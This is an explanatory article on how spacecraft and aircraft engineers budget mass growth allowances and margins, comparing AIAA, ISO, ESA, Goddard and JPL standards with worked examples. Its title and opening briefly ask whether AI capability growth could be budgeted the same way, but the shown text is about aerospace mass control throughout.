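# Mass and power growth allowances in spacecraft and aircraft development, and whether AI capability growth could be budgeted the same way

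## Why vehicles gain weight during design, and the terms used to track it

Mass growth is the increase in the mass of a spacecraft or aircraft between its first credible estimate and its delivery. It occurs in nearly every project, and Heineman and Livingston (1976), in *Mass Properties*, written for a NASA evaluation of solar power satellites, wrote that it usually ranges from 5 percent for low-risk aircraft to 50 percent for complex, advanced spacecraft. Engineers add an allowance to each part for the growth they expect and hold a further margin over the whole vehicle for the growth they can't foresee. Both shrink as drawings replace sketches and weighed hardware replaces drawings. Engineers budget electrical power in much the same way. AI developers have a roughly similar problem, since a model can become more capable after the tests on which they based their safeguards. It is an open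 question whether they could budget for that growth in the same way.

### A fixed limit and a growing vehicle

Weight growth is a serious problem because the mass limit usually can't rise with it. A launcher can lift only a certain mass to a given orbit, and a project often has to choose its launcher long before anyone can weigh the spacecraft. An airline buys an aircraft on a promised range and payload. Regulations also set mass limits. HAW Hamburg's *Mass and Center of Gravity*, a chapter of lecture notes on aircraft design, gives 5,700 kg as the highest take-off mass at which an aircraft could qualify under the simpler European rules for small aeroplanes, and manufacturers often design right up to that limit.

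Karpati, Hyde and colleagues write in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, a paper from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, that as a satellite nears its launcher's mass limit, the team starts saving mass by giving up performance, spending more money, taking longer or accepting more risk. They add that almost all the programmes sponsors cancel are overweight, though some overweight programmes survive.

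For a spacecraft that has to change its own orbit, the rocket equation makes matters worse:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in velocity the mission needs, vₑ is the speed of the engine's exhaust, m₀ is the mass with propellant aboard and m₁ is the dry mass, without it. For a Δv of 2,000 m/s and an exhaust speed of 3,100 m/s, m₀/m₁ is about 1.91, so each extra kilogram of dry mass needs about 0.9 kg more propellant. A spacecraft of 1,000 kg dry would weigh 1,906 kg at launch. A launcher that can lift 2,000 kg would have 94 kg to spare, which allows 49 kg of dry growth and the 45 kg of propellant that growth requires. Dry growth of 5 percent would exceed the launcher's limit, even without counting the larger tanks needed for the extra propellant. For the same reason, ESA's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) has engineers in the earliest studies calculate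 propellant for the estimated dry mass plus a 20 percent margin.

Aircraft have a longer chain of weight increases. A heavier aeroplane needs more lift and so a larger wing. The extra lift adds drag, which requires more thrust and fuel, and the landing gear has to support all the added weight. The HAW Hamburg notes call this the snowball effect because each addition is also weight that must be lifted. In Virginia Tech's *Initial Sizing* (2024), one of the two terms in the power needed for cruise rises with the square of the weight.

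How far does the snowball roll? Scholz (2024), in *The Aircraft Mass Growth and Reduction Factor*, assumes that designers resize the whole aircraft to restore its range, and that empty mass and fuel each stay a constant fraction of take-off mass while they do it. Take-off mass then rises, for each kilogram added, by

k = 1 / (1 − empty fraction − fuel fraction)

If structure and equipment make up 50 percent of an airliner's mass and fuel makes up 26 percent, 24 percent is left for payload, so k is 1/0.24, or about 4.2. Scholz calculates the same average for subsonic passenger aircraft. The factor is 3.1 for the ATR 72 (a short-range propeller aircraft), 6.5 for the Boeing 747-400 and 15.6 for Concorde. k goes to infinity as the sum of the two fractions approaches one, at which point no aircraft of any size could carry the payload.

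I would be wrong to read 4.2 as exact for a small change, since seats and avionics don't grow with the wing.

In his *Kitplanes* column *Wind Tunnel*, the aircraft designer Barnaby Wainfan calculates how much heavier a 1,700-pound two-seater becomes when a 50-pound item is added. The aircraft needs about 15 pounds of extra wing to keep the same stall speed and 7.5 pounds of extra fuel to keep the same range, so the total increase is 72.5 pounds, or 1.45 times the weight of the original item. Wainfan leaves out growth in the engine and landing gear, and estimates that the full multiplier for conventional aeroplanes can be as high as three. Scholz's formula would give a multiplier of more than four for the same two-seater.

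These factors apply while the design is still open. Once the wing exists, added weight reduces the fuel, passengers or cargo the aircraft can carry. If the airliner above turns out 5 percent heavier than planned when empty, and its take-off mass and fuel are fixed, it loses about 10 percent of its payload.

In spacecraft too, growth in one subsystem causes growth in others, and Karpati and colleagues consider it lucky when this spiral converges at all. Margin can stop the spiral because a structure with spare capacity can use some of it to carry a heavier battery without changing.

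### Where the extra mass comes from

Engineers make early mass estimates before designing the vehicle in detail. A proposal may estimate a panel's mass from just its area and thickness, but the final drawing adds joints, stiffeners and cable clamps. *MIL-STD-1811* (1991), a U.S. Air Force standard for controlling the mass of space vehicles, requires the current estimate to include some mass for undefined details, so even a careful estimate is partly a guess.

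Other items are left off the list entirely. Wainfan, writing in Kitplanes, gives the example of designers who account for the engine, seats and avionics but forget the racks, mounts and fasteners that hold them in place. Designers also tend to underestimate the weight of the parts they do remember. Wainfan recommends estimating from the weights of real, flying aeroplanes, because those weights include the parts designers forget.

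Tests also add mass, as when a bracket cracks on the vibration table and engineers make it thicker. Karpati and colleagues describe a list of "mass threats", each with an estimated mass and a probability. Teams usually review the list together with the project's risks, because reducing a risk often requires a heavier design. When a threat comes true, engineers add its mass to the estimate and remove it from the list. The list can also include possible savings, but those come true less often.

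Vehicles also gain weight when requirements change. The U.S. Air Force standard calls a change in-scope if the contractor may make it to meet the existing design requirements. A thicker bracket is in-scope if the original one could not survive the specified launch. An out-of-scope change lies beyond the current contract, such as a second camera that the customer decides it wants. Even a fully defined proposal for such a change stays out-of-scope until an official contract change authorises it, though engineers can estimate its weight from the proposal. They can estimate the weight of undefined changes only from past programmes, and the customer may tell the contractor to leave these changes out of the allowance.

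### From basic mass to the limit

Engineers keep these kinds of growth separate by adding them one at a time, each on top of the last. MacKenzie and Burgess (2016) set out the full sequence in *Satellite Mass Growth*, a study for the U.S. National Reconnaissance Office, which buys the country's spy satellites. The table uses invented masses to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Example | What it covers | Name in the ISO standard |
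|---|---:|---|---|
| Basic mass | 1,000 kg | Best estimate of the latest design | Basic mass |
| + Mass growth allowance | 150 kg | Growth expected from an immature design | Mass growth allowance |
| = Predicted mass | 1,150 kg | Expected mass at delivery | Predicted mass |
| + Mass margin | 100 kg | Omissions and refined requirements | Contractor or system margin |
| = Allowable mass | 1,250 kg | Limit for the contractor | Contractor limit |
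| + Customer reserve | 50 kg | Out-of-scope changes | Customer reserve |
| = Mass limit | 1,300 kg | Most the mission can bear | Mission limit |

The right-hand column comes from ISO's *Space systems — Mass properties control* (2022), the international standard on the subject. In 1991 the Air Force let its growth allowance include out-of-scope changes, whereas ISO limits the allowance to in-scope changes and gives the customer a separate reserve. A contractor who stays within the allowable mass has therefore met its obligation even if the customer has used the whole reserve.

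Percentages need care. In the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), a supplement that adapts the main American standard to U.S. Air Force satellites, the formulas are:

Growth allowance (%) = (predicted mass − basic mass) / basic mass × 100

Mass margin (%) = (allowable mass − predicted mass) / basic mass × 100

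The margin in the table is therefore 10 percent. Dividing that 100 kg by the allowable mass instead gives 8 percent for the same vehicle.

If the allowance were exactly right, basic mass would rise, the allowance would shrink by the same amount, and predicted mass would stay constant until delivery. This is consistent with ISO's definition of predicted mass as an estimate of the final mass. MacKenzie and Burgess instead expect predicted mass to rise as requirements mature, and leave the margin to absorb the rise. A rising predicted mass on a trend chart is therefore a sign of a bad forecast under the ISO definition, but normal under theirs.

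Beech (2013), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes in *Mass Properties for Space Systems Standards Development* that the American standard applies this ladder to dry mass. He also separates mass margin from performance margin, the gap between what a vehicle should achieve and what it must achieve. Engineers should calculate performance from predicted mass, because the vehicle will probably become heavier than its basic mass and perform worse than that figure suggests.

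### The milestones

Projects check the ladder at a series of milestones. The first is contract award, called authorization to proceed (ATP) in the standards. At the system requirements review, the customer and contractor settle what the vehicle must do. The preliminary design review checks whether the chosen design can do it within its limits, and the critical design review checks whether the detailed design is ready to build. A system integration review follows, before the parts are assembled and tested. The last milestone is launch.

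MacKenzie and Burgess, using the National Reconnaissance Office's schedule records, place the requirements review 7 percent of the way from contract award to launch, the preliminary design review at 22 percent and the critical design review at 39 percent. More than half the schedule remains when the detailed design is supposedly finished, and removing mass gets more expensive the later a project tries it.

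The terms also don't always match between organisations. In NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020), engineers at the agency's Engineering and Safety Center recommended clarifying how ATP corresponds to NASA's own decision points. This matters because a growth figure means little unless the reader knows when measurement began.

### Measurement uncertainty and factors of safety

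The Space and Missile Systems Center warns against confusing a growth allowance with uncertainty. The allowance applies only to mass and is always zero or positive. Uncertainty comes from weighing, analysis and manufacturing tolerances, and it also applies to quantities such as the centre of mass. It can be negative, since a box may weigh slightly less than its measured weight.

Growth allowances and uncertainties add up differently. Four boxes with a growth allowance of 1 kg each need a total allowance of 4 kg. Four boxes with an independent uncertainty of ±1 kg each have a combined uncertainty of about ±2 kg if engineers take the square root of the summed squares, one of the methods the Center permits. The combined uncertainty is smaller because high and low errors partly cancel, whereas nearly all growth is in one direction. Once a finished box has been weighed, its growth allowance falls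 to zero, but the scale's uncertainty remains.

A structural factor of safety covers load and strength. Aircraft designers estimate the greatest load they expect in service, the limit load, and make the structure strong enough for a higher one, the ultimate load. The ratio in the HAW Hamburg notes is 1.5, so a large airliner with a limit load of 2.5 times its weight must withstand 3.75 times its weight. This factor stays the same as the design becomes more detailed. A project cannot use it to absorb weight growth, because extra weight raises the loads. If a small aeroplane designed for 3.8 times its weight becomes 10 percent heavier and is not strengthened, it can withstand only about 3.5 times its new weight.

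### The standards

The American rules began as military ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Properties Control Requirements for Missile and Space Vehicles* (1971) was revision B of specification MIL-M-38310. MIL-STD-1811 replaced it in 1991, and a handbook, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Mass Properties Control for Space Vehicles* (1998), later replaced MIL-STD-1811.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, then took over. It replaced its 1999 recommended practice with *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2006), known as S-120-2006, which also drew together the military documents. MacKenzie and Burgess compared their satellites with this edition. Its successor, S-120A, is *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), an American national standard meant to be used with a how-to guide from the Society of Allied Weight Engineers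 (SAWE). SAWE's *Standard available for public review* (2019) reports a vote that year to reaffirm S-120A for another five years.

ISO first published the international standard, ISO 22010, in 2007. It lists the main changes in the second edition, from 2022, as an updated reference to the AIAA standard and a new reference to the SAWE guide, so its rules remain close to theirs.

In June 2025, AIAA (2025) announced that it had approved a revision project for a newer American edition, S-120B, and was looking for experts to join the committee. The American National Standards Institute's web store still lists the 2015 text, reaffirmed in 2019, as the most recent.

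## How the growth allowance for each part is calculated

The calculation starts with a list of everything on the vehicle. Engineers write down each item's basic mass, classify the item by hardware type and design maturity, and look up a percentage for that combination. They then multiply each mass by its percentage and add up the results:

Allowance = g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + … + gₙmₙ

Here m is an item's basic mass and g is its growth allowance percentage. The predicted mass is the total basic mass plus the allowance. As the design advances, engineers revise the basic masses, reclassify the items and recalculate the total. A 2003 draft of ISO's mass standard recommends updating the figures for every status report, monthly until the critical design review and quarterly after it.

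The list covers only dry mass, because propellant has its own margins. Under the U.S. Air Force rule on undefined details, a panel's basic mass includes the adhesive it will need, even if nobody has drawn the adhesive yet.

A project could skip the list and apply one percentage to the whole vehicle. NASA's sizing tool for nuclear power systems on the Moon or Mars adds a flat 20 percent. *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation of the Fission Surface Power* (Charoenboonvivat) proposes a way to get probabilistic mass estimates from that tool. A flat rate may be enough for a rough concept, but it can't show which parts are still likely to grow.

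Aircraft engineers have typically applied one growth rate to everything in a design phase and lowered it over time. *Agile Weight Maturity*, a paper on aircraft, argues against this because structures and subsystems mature at different rates, and some aircraft use much more off-the-shelf equipment than others. It assigns each component to one of five categories, from initial estimate to actual weight. Applying the allowance to individual parts is also the preferred method in ISO's draft, because it generally gives the most accurate picture of the programme.

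### Maturity classes and percentages

The current American standard, AIAA's S-120A-2015, defines the classes by how the mass figure was obtained. A bracket, for example, is "estimated" while its mass comes from a rough sketch, a formula or an experienced guess. It moves to "layout" when engineers calculate the mass from a conceptual drawing, before they size the bracket for its loads. "Preliminary design" runs from that first sizing until the final structural, thermal or manufacturing analysis. "Released design" means someone has signed off the drawing and sent it out for purchase or production.

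"Existing hardware" is an item whose mass comes from a catalogue or from a measurement on another programme. Engineers assume that the new vehicle can use it unchanged. They treat an item that needs a major modification as a layout, and one that needs a minor modification as a preliminary design.

Flight hardware that has been weighed has no growth allowance. Customer-supplied equipment usually has none either, because engineers list it at its specified maximum mass.

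These are the percentages in the 2015 edition:

| Hardware | Estimated | Layout | Preliminary design | Released design | Existing hardware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Electronics, under 5 kg | 20–35 | 15–30 | 5–20 | 5–10 | 1–5 |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 15–25 | 10–20 | 3–15 | 2–10 | 1–3 |
| Electronics, over 15 kg | 10–20 | 5–15 | 3–12 | 2–10 | 1–3 |
| Primary structure | 18–25 | 10–20 | 4–15 | 2–6 | 1–3 |
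| Secondary structure | 20–35 | 10–25 | 8–15 | 3–8 | 1–5 |
| Mechanisms | 18–25 | 10–20 | 5–15 | 3–4 | 1–3 |
| Propulsion and fluid systems | 15–25 | 10–20 | 5–15 | 2–7 | 1–3 |
| Batteries | 20–25 | 10–20 | 5–15 | 3–7 | 1–3 |
| Wire harness | 50–100 | 15–45 | 10–25 | 3–10 | 1–5 |
| Solar array | 20–35 | 10–20 | 5–15 | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| Life support and crew systems | 20–30 | 10–20 | 5–15 | 3–8 | 1–4 |
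| Thermal control | 30–50 | 15–30 | 8–15 | 3–8 | 1–3 |
| Instruments | 25–75 | 20–30 | 10–25 | 3–5 | 1–3 |

The wire harness, the cabling that connects the equipment, starts with the highest percentages. Engineers can't settle a cable's length until they know where the boxes at each end will go. Small electronics boxes have higher percentages than large ones, presumably because an extra connector or bracket is a larger share of a small box.

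MacKenzie and Burgess reproduce the single percentages that the 2006 edition gave for the estimated class. The allowance was 30 percent for electronics below 5 kg, 25 percent from 5 to 15 kg and 20 percent above 15 kg. It was 30 percent for solar arrays, 60 percent for harness, and 25 percent each for structures, mechanisms, thermal control, batteries and propulsion.

ISO's 2003 draft has a similar table of ranges, compiled from several sets of historical data. Most of its figures match AIAA's 2015 figures, but the range for estimated harness starts at 25 percent instead of 50, and the range for estimated thermal control is 15 to 30 percent instead of 30 to 50. Under the draft, each contractor must develop percentages from its own records, and those without records can use the table.

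Records from several programmes would help engineers set growth allowances, provided they show how mature each item was when its mass was estimated. NASA engineers began a shared database with data from Apollo, the Space Launch System (NASA's heavy launcher) and two planetary probes, including design maturity where it is available. They suggested using it to set component allowances for each project phase.

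### A 500 kg spacecraft

Take a spacecraft with a basic dry mass of 500 kg, whose parts are all at the estimated stage. With the 2006 percentages, the calculation is:

| Item | Basic mass (kg) | Percentage | Allowance (kg) | Predicted mass (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Structure | 200 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| Electronics, ten 10 kg boxes | 100 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Battery | 40 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Solar array | 60 | 30 | 18 | 78 |
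| Harness | 40 | 60 | 24 | 64 |
| Propulsion | 60 | 25 | 15 | 75 |
| **Total** | **500** | **28.4** | **142** | **642** |

The harness is 8 percent of the basic mass but 17 percent of the allowance. The size classes for electronics apply to each box, so the engineer looks up the percentage for a 10 kg box. Entering the electronics as a single 100 kg item would give 20 percent and make the allowance 5 kg too small.

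The combined allowance of 28.4 percent is an average weighted by mass. The Space and Missile Systems Center calls the combined allowance a strong indicator of design maturity, since it falls as more of the vehicle reaches the later classes.

Suppose the structure's drawings are finished and released while everything else is still at the estimated stage. The 2015 AIAA table and the ISO draft both give 2 to 6 percent for released structure, so 4 percent is a reasonable figure. If the drawings confirm the original 200 kg, the structure's allowance falls from 50 kg to 8 kg, and the spacecraft's predicted mass falls from 642 kg to 600 kg.

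More often the drawings will show a heavier structure, since that is the growth the allowance was there to cover. The result depends on how much heavier:

| Structure on released drawings (kg) | Total basic mass (kg) | Total allowance (kg) | Predicted mass (kg) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 230 | 530 | 101 | 631 |
| 240 | 540 | 102 | 642 |
| 250 | 550 | 102 | 652 |

The structure can therefore gain about 40 kg before the predicted mass exceeds the original forecast. At 250 kg it has used up its 50 kg allowance, and it still needs another 10 kg of allowance at the released-drawing stage. The total allowance is about the same in every row, so a manager also has to look at the predicted mass to tell a structure that stayed at 200 kg from one that reached 250 kg.

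### The European scale

ESA uses a much shorter scale in its early studies of science missions. Off-the-shelf equipment gets at least 5 percent, or at least 10 percent if it needs minor changes. New equipment and equipment that needs major modification get at least 20 percent. These percentages are the same for every type of hardware. ESA also adds a 20 percent margin for the whole spacecraft.

If everything on the 500 kg spacecraft were new, ESA's minimum allowance would be 100 kg, compared with 142 kg under the 2006 AIAA figures. Suppose instead that the battery and propulsion came off the shelf and the electronics needed only minor changes. The minimum would then be 75 kg:

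- 40 kg for the structure
- 12 kg for the solar array
- 10 kg for the electronics
- 8 kg for the harness
- 3 kg for the propulsion
- 2 kg for the battery

ESA's scale is easy to apply when a study team has little more than a list of equipment, and it leaves less room for argument about percentages. It also tends to give reused equipment a larger allowance, since its minimum of 5 percent is the most that AIAA allows for existing hardware. But a new item gets the same minimum whether its estimate is a guess or comes from a detailed layout, which matters less in an early study than it would during construction.

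The largest difference is in the harness, where ESA's minimum for new equipment is 20 percent and AIAA's figure in 2006 was 60 percent. ESA also requires engineers to assume that the harness makes up at least 5 percent of the spacecraft's nominal dry mass, which includes the allowances for individual items. If an engineer had listed only 15 kg of wiring for the example spacecraft, the 2006 AIAA percentage would have raised it to 24 kg. ESA's 5 percent rule would raise it to about 29 kg, because the rule is based on the spacecraft's mass rather than the engineer's estimate. If the engineer had already estimated 40 kg, the 5 percent rule would change nothing, and the 2006 AIAA percentage would give a larger allowance than ESA's.

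### Why engineers add the allowances

Growth allowances are added together, which gives 142 kg for the six lines of the example. Combining them like measurement errors, by taking the square root of the summed squares, would give only 66 kg.

Each allowance is the growth that engineers expect in an item, so they add the allowances together. If they expect the structure to gain 50 kg and the battery 10 kg, they expect the two together to gain 60 kg, whether or not the causes are related. Taking the square root of the summed squares is a way to combine the scatter around those expectations.

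The root-sum-square answer would also depend on how finely engineers divided the list. Entering the ten electronics boxes separately would lower it from 66 kg to 62 kg, and also splitting the structure into twenty panels of 10 kg each would lower it to 38 kg, although the spacecraft would be the same. The plain sum is 142 kg in all three cases.

The two calculations are easy to confuse because they can start from the same percentages. SAWE's *Mass Properties Reporting* (2023), a sample paper with invented data, takes percentages from a growth table and treats them as uncertainties. Its example includes composite panels of 13.25 lb at 35 percent, thermal blankets of 2.75 lb at 25 percent, and a bracket and a harness at 1 percent or less. The combined uncertainty is ±4.69 lb, nearly all of it from the panels. Treated as growth allowances, the same percentages would add up to 5.39 lb. The sample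 table also assigns weighed items 0.1 to 1 percent for their remaining uncertainty.

*Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft* attributes an aircraft's weight gain to errors in its first weight breakdown, even though it assumes that the overestimates and underestimates balance. Under this hypothesis, the parts that turn out lighter than estimated do not make up for those that turn out heavier.

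That happens only if the overestimated parts lose less mass than the underestimated parts gain. Suppose the estimate for one part is 10 kg too low and the estimate for another is 10 kg too high. The first part has to gain the full 10 kg or it won't do its job. The second could lose 10 kg, but its designer is already within the weight target and has little reason to spend time making it lighter. If it loses only 4 kg, the aircraft is 6 kg heavier than planned.

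This is also a good reason for the Space and Missile Systems Center's rule that an allowance is always zero or positive. If allowances could be negative, a saving an engineer hoped to make in one part could cancel the growth expected in another. Possible savings go on the list of mass threats instead.

A heavier spacecraft is usually harder to turn, but computer models calculate its moments of inertia (its resistance to turning) from basic mass. When a larger inertia would make a requirement harder to meet, the Center has engineers multiply the calculated inertia by the ratio of predicted to basic mass. For the example spacecraft, this ratio is 642/500, so they would raise the inertias by 28.4 percent.

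### Who decides how mature a part is

The engineer responsible for an item normally sets its basic mass and maturity class, and the project builds its total from these entries. This makes sense because the battery engineer, for example, knows whether the supplier has finished the drawings, which a manager working from the top down may not know. Under the ISO draft, a mass properties engineer also keeps the database for the whole vehicle and directly analyses the items that run through it, such as structure, wiring and propellant lines.

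The method is weak because maturity is partly a judgement, and the people who make it often have an interest in the answer. A contractor that wants its design to look light can overstate maturity. If someone records the example spacecraft's structure as released when it is still at the estimated stage, the predicted mass drops by 42 kg even though the spacecraft hasn't changed. The structure may still grow by that 42 kg later, when the extra mass is more expensive to deal with.

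Engineers may also set an allowance too low in good faith, giving 2 percent to a box from an earlier satellite because they believe it will work unchanged. MacKenzie and Burgess found that most of the boxes listed in their satellite contracts as needing no new design were eventually modified. The Space and Missile Systems Center counts a part as heritage only if its design is unchanged and it meets the criteria for qualification by similarity, which means that earlier tests of a similar part can replace new ones.

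Engineers can also understate a part's maturity to keep spare mass. If the ten electronics boxes were existing hardware, a 2 percent allowance would be 2 kg. By classing them as estimated, the engineer gets 25 kg, which leaves 23 kg to spare if something else goes wrong. This may do little harm if one engineer does it, but if many do, the spacecraft's predicted mass will be too high and the project may pay for mass reductions it doesn't need.

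*The Use of Contingencies in Predicting and Controlling Vehicle Weight Growth*, a paper from the missile industry, calls contingency factors a popular way to account for growth. But even an allowance set in good faith can encourage growth. A designer who knows that a part has a 25 percent allowance may treat it as permission to use all of it, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

Some classes are easier to check than others because a reviewer can ask to see a released drawing or a weighing record. It is harder to tell when a sketch has become a layout. Even when everyone agrees on the class, the 2015 table gives a range of percentages to choose from. The 500 kg spacecraft's allowance could be anywhere from 100 to 161 kg, even with all its parts correctly classed as estimated and all its structure treated as primary. This 61 kg spread is larger than the 42 kg error from misclassifying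 the structure. A project can narrow the spread by choosing one percentage in advance for each combination of part type and class, and requiring a written reason for any exception.

Reviews are the other defence. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the U.S. government on space programmes, instructs reviewers in a checklist to examine the basis of the mass estimate, the heritage data and the maturity status together with the growth allowance. Beech recommends showing basic mass, predicted mass and the share of mass in each maturity category, preferably on a single sheet. If 200 kg of structure moved from the estimated to the calculated category in one month, a reviewer would see the change next to the drop in predicted mass and could ask for the drawings.

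A project can also compare its figures with those of earlier spacecraft. Karajeh (2020), in *Use of Mass Growth Allowance to Dynamically Manage Mass Risk*, proposes a feedback method with upper and lower boundaries that draw on heritage spacecraft and change during the project. An allowance far below the usual range for that stage would be a reason to check for overstated maturity, and one far above it would be a reason to look for hidden reserves. Either could also have a legitimate explanation, such as an unusual amount of reused equipment, so reviewers can use the comparison only to decide what to examine.

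## How allowance and margin shrink from contract award to launch

A depletion schedule sets out in advance how much allowance and margin a project should still have at each milestone. For U.S. Air Force satellites, the Space and Missile Systems Center recommends a schedule that grades a design green, yellow or red at five points. All figures are percentages of basic mass, and "15 / 9" means green above 15 percent, red at 9 percent or below, and yellow in between.

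| Milestone | Growth allowance | Mass margin | Mass margin if mostly heritage | Allowance plus margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract award | 15 / 9 | 15 / 10 | 8 / 5.5 | 30 / 19 |
| Preliminary design review | 12 / 8 | 9 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 21 / 13 |
| Critical design review | 7 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 12 / 7 |
| Released design | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| Final | 0 | green above 1 | green above 1 | green above 1 |

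A large allowance means the design is immature, but it earns a green grade at contract award because nearly every new design is immature at that stage. A small allowance there suggests that engineers have overstated how finished their parts are. By the final row, engineers have weighed the vehicle and the allowance is zero.

The heritage column applies when more than half the design by mass is unchanged from earlier vehicles. It cuts the margin needed for green by 40 to 47 percent at the first three points and by a quarter at released design, but the Center didn't add matching columns for the allowance or the total. For example, if 60 percent of a satellite's mass is existing hardware with a 2 percent allowance and the rest is new hardware with a 28 percent allowance, the overall allowance is 12.4 percent, which is yellow at contract award. A 9 percent margin would be green in the heritage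 column, but the total of 21.4 percent would be yellow. A reviewer has to work out whether the yellow total is a warning or just the result of reusing hardware. The lower margin is also risky, because a part that engineers expected to reuse unchanged may need modification.

### The rules at Goddard, JPL and ESA

NASA's centres use similar schedules, but they only set a minimum for the margin. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) require this margin on top of whatever growth allowance the parts need. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Design Principles* (2025) do the same but start with a higher minimum, at the mission definition review that opens the preliminary design phase.

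| Milestone | Air Force, for green | Goddard | JPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract award | over 15% | – | – |
| System requirements review | – | over 15% | – |
| Mission definition review | – | – | at least 23% |
| Preliminary design review | over 9% | over 10% | at least 12% |
| Critical design review | over 5% | over 5% | at least 5% |
| Released design | over 2% | – | – |
| System integration review | – | over 2% | at least 2% |
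| Final or launch | over 1% | 0% | 0% |

The three organisations nearly agree from the critical design review onwards. The early figures are harder to compare because the milestones differ.

JPL's older margin requirements were multiples of 5 percent. It chose the new figures of 23 and 12 percent so that, with a reasonable growth allowance added, they would give roughly the same protection. JPL expects projects to hold even more margin before the mission definition review, but leaves the amount to the study team and its reviewers.

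Goddard also requires more than 15 percent at all times before the system requirements review. After that, its minimum falls gradually between milestones, so halfway between the preliminary and critical design reviews a project needs about 7.5 percent. Karpati and colleagues describe projects that lower the minimum in steps instead. Such a project could be below the minimum the day before a review and above it the day after without changing anything on the spacecraft.

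ESA's rules for early science studies have no depletion schedule. They require a system margin of 20 percent, calculated on a nominal dry mass that already includes the 5, 10 or 20 percent allowances for individual items. ESA therefore divides by predicted mass, whereas the Air Force, Goddard and JPL all divide by basic mass. ESA's 20 percent equals 24 percent of basic mass if all the equipment is new, and 21 percent if it is all off the shelf.

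### One spacecraft, several percentages

The 500 kg spacecraft from the previous section had a growth allowance of 142 kg and a predicted mass of 642 kg. Suppose its allowable dry mass is 720 kg. At contract award it has a margin of 78 kg, which engineers could report in at least three ways:

| Denominator | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic mass | 78 / 500 | 15.6% |
| Predicted mass | 78 / 642 | 12.1% |
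| Allowable mass | 78 / 720 | 10.8% |

The allowance is 28.4 percent of basic mass and the margin is 15.6 percent. Both are green, as is their total of 44 percent. The spacecraft would pass Goddard's 15 percent rule by 3 kg but fail JPL's 23 percent rule, which requires 115 kg of margin and therefore an allowable mass of 757 kg.

Karpati and colleagues divide the margin by predicted mass. They report that Goddard's early design laboratory typically uses a 30 percent margin for first concepts. By their formula, this spacecraft would need 193 kg of margin and an allowable mass of about 835 kg. So a spacecraft that just passes the 2025 Goddard rule could be judged well over its mass limit in an early study at the same centre. JPL advises engineers to give the formula whenever they quote a margin.

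The European calculation starts from the same 500 kg. If all the equipment is new, ESA's minimum allowance brings it to 600 kg, and the system margin brings it to 720 kg:

500 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 720

The spacecraft therefore meets ESA's rule exactly. Of the 220 kg between basic mass and the limit, ESA allocates 100 kg to item allowances and 120 kg to system margin, while the Air Force calculation allocates 142 kg to item allowances and leaves 78 kg as margin.

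Two engineers who mix the two systems could reach different totals and both honestly claim to have used a 20 percent margin. An engineer who took ESA's 20 percent as a share of basic mass would hold only 100 kg of margin and stop at 700 kg, which is 20 kg too low. One who kept the American item allowances and then applied ESA's system margin would need 642 × 1.2, or about 770 kg.

### The same spacecraft at critical design review

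An allowable mass of 720 kg also lets the project turn the schedule into a limit on basic mass at each milestone. For the combined allowance and margin, the grades change at these points:

| Milestone | Green below | Red from |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract award | 554 kg | 605 kg |
| Preliminary design review | 595 kg | 637 kg |
| Critical design review | 643 kg | 673 kg |
| Released design | 686 kg | 699 kg |
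| Final | 713 kg | – |

The rising figures show how much growth the schedule permits. A vehicle that began just below 554 kg could gain almost 29 percent by its final weighing and keep a green rating on the combined figure throughout.

Now suppose the spacecraft reaches its critical design review, and most of its parts have become mature enough to bring the allowance down to 8 percent. Its grade depends on how much basic mass it has gained along the way:

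| | Moderate growth | Heavy growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic mass | 620 kg | 660 kg |
| Growth allowance, 8% | 49.6 kg | 52.8 kg |
| Predicted mass | 669.6 kg | 712.8 kg |
| Mass margin | 50.4 kg | 7.2 kg |
| Margin over basic mass | 8.1%, green | 1.1%, red |
| Allowance plus margin | 16.1%, green | 9.1%, yellow |

At 620 kg the spacecraft is 24 percent heavier than at contract award and still has a healthy margin, but another 40 kg would use up most of it. With an 8 percent allowance, the margin is in the yellow warning zone only between about 637 and 649 kg, so one month of large mass growth could take the design straight from green to red.

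The heavy design also shows why the Air Force grades allowance, margin and their total separately. Its total is graded only yellow, because most of the remaining 60 kg is an allowance for growth that engineers still expect. The margin grade shows that almost nothing is left for unexpected growth.

The total is also useful because relabelling can't improve it. If the team cut the allowance on the 660 kg design from 8 to 4 percent without changing any hardware, the margin would rise from 1.1 to 5.1 percent. This would satisfy the minimums at Goddard Space Flight Center and JPL and turn the Air Force margin grade green. But the Air Force allowance grade would turn red, and the total would stay at 9.1 percent. Goddard guards against such relabelling by requiring the engineer responsible for each item to set its allowance from the item's type and maturity, and by forbidding managers from imposing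 a single percentage from above.

### Monthly reports and lists of threats

Projects usually track mass every month so that they can catch a shrinking margin before the next review. Engineers plot basic and predicted mass against the allowable mass to see the trend. In the 2007 edition of its standard, ISO considered a simple history chart and a table comparing predictions with requirements enough for a programme with adequate margins. The Space and Missile Systems Center prefers data files to PDFs for large data sets, presumably so that reviewers can recalculate the totals.

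The chart covers the current design, so the project keeps its list of mass threats and opportunities beside it. Beech calls the result of adding these possible changes a mass forecast. One way to calculate it is to multiply each change by its probability. The 620 kg design might have this list:

| Possible change | Mass | Probability | Weighted mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More radiation shielding | +20 kg | 50% | +10 kg |
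| Stiffer panels | +15 kg | 40% | +6 kg |
| Larger battery | +10 kg | 20% | +2 kg |
| Lighter brackets | −8 kg | 25% | −2 kg |
| **Total** | | | **+16 kg** |

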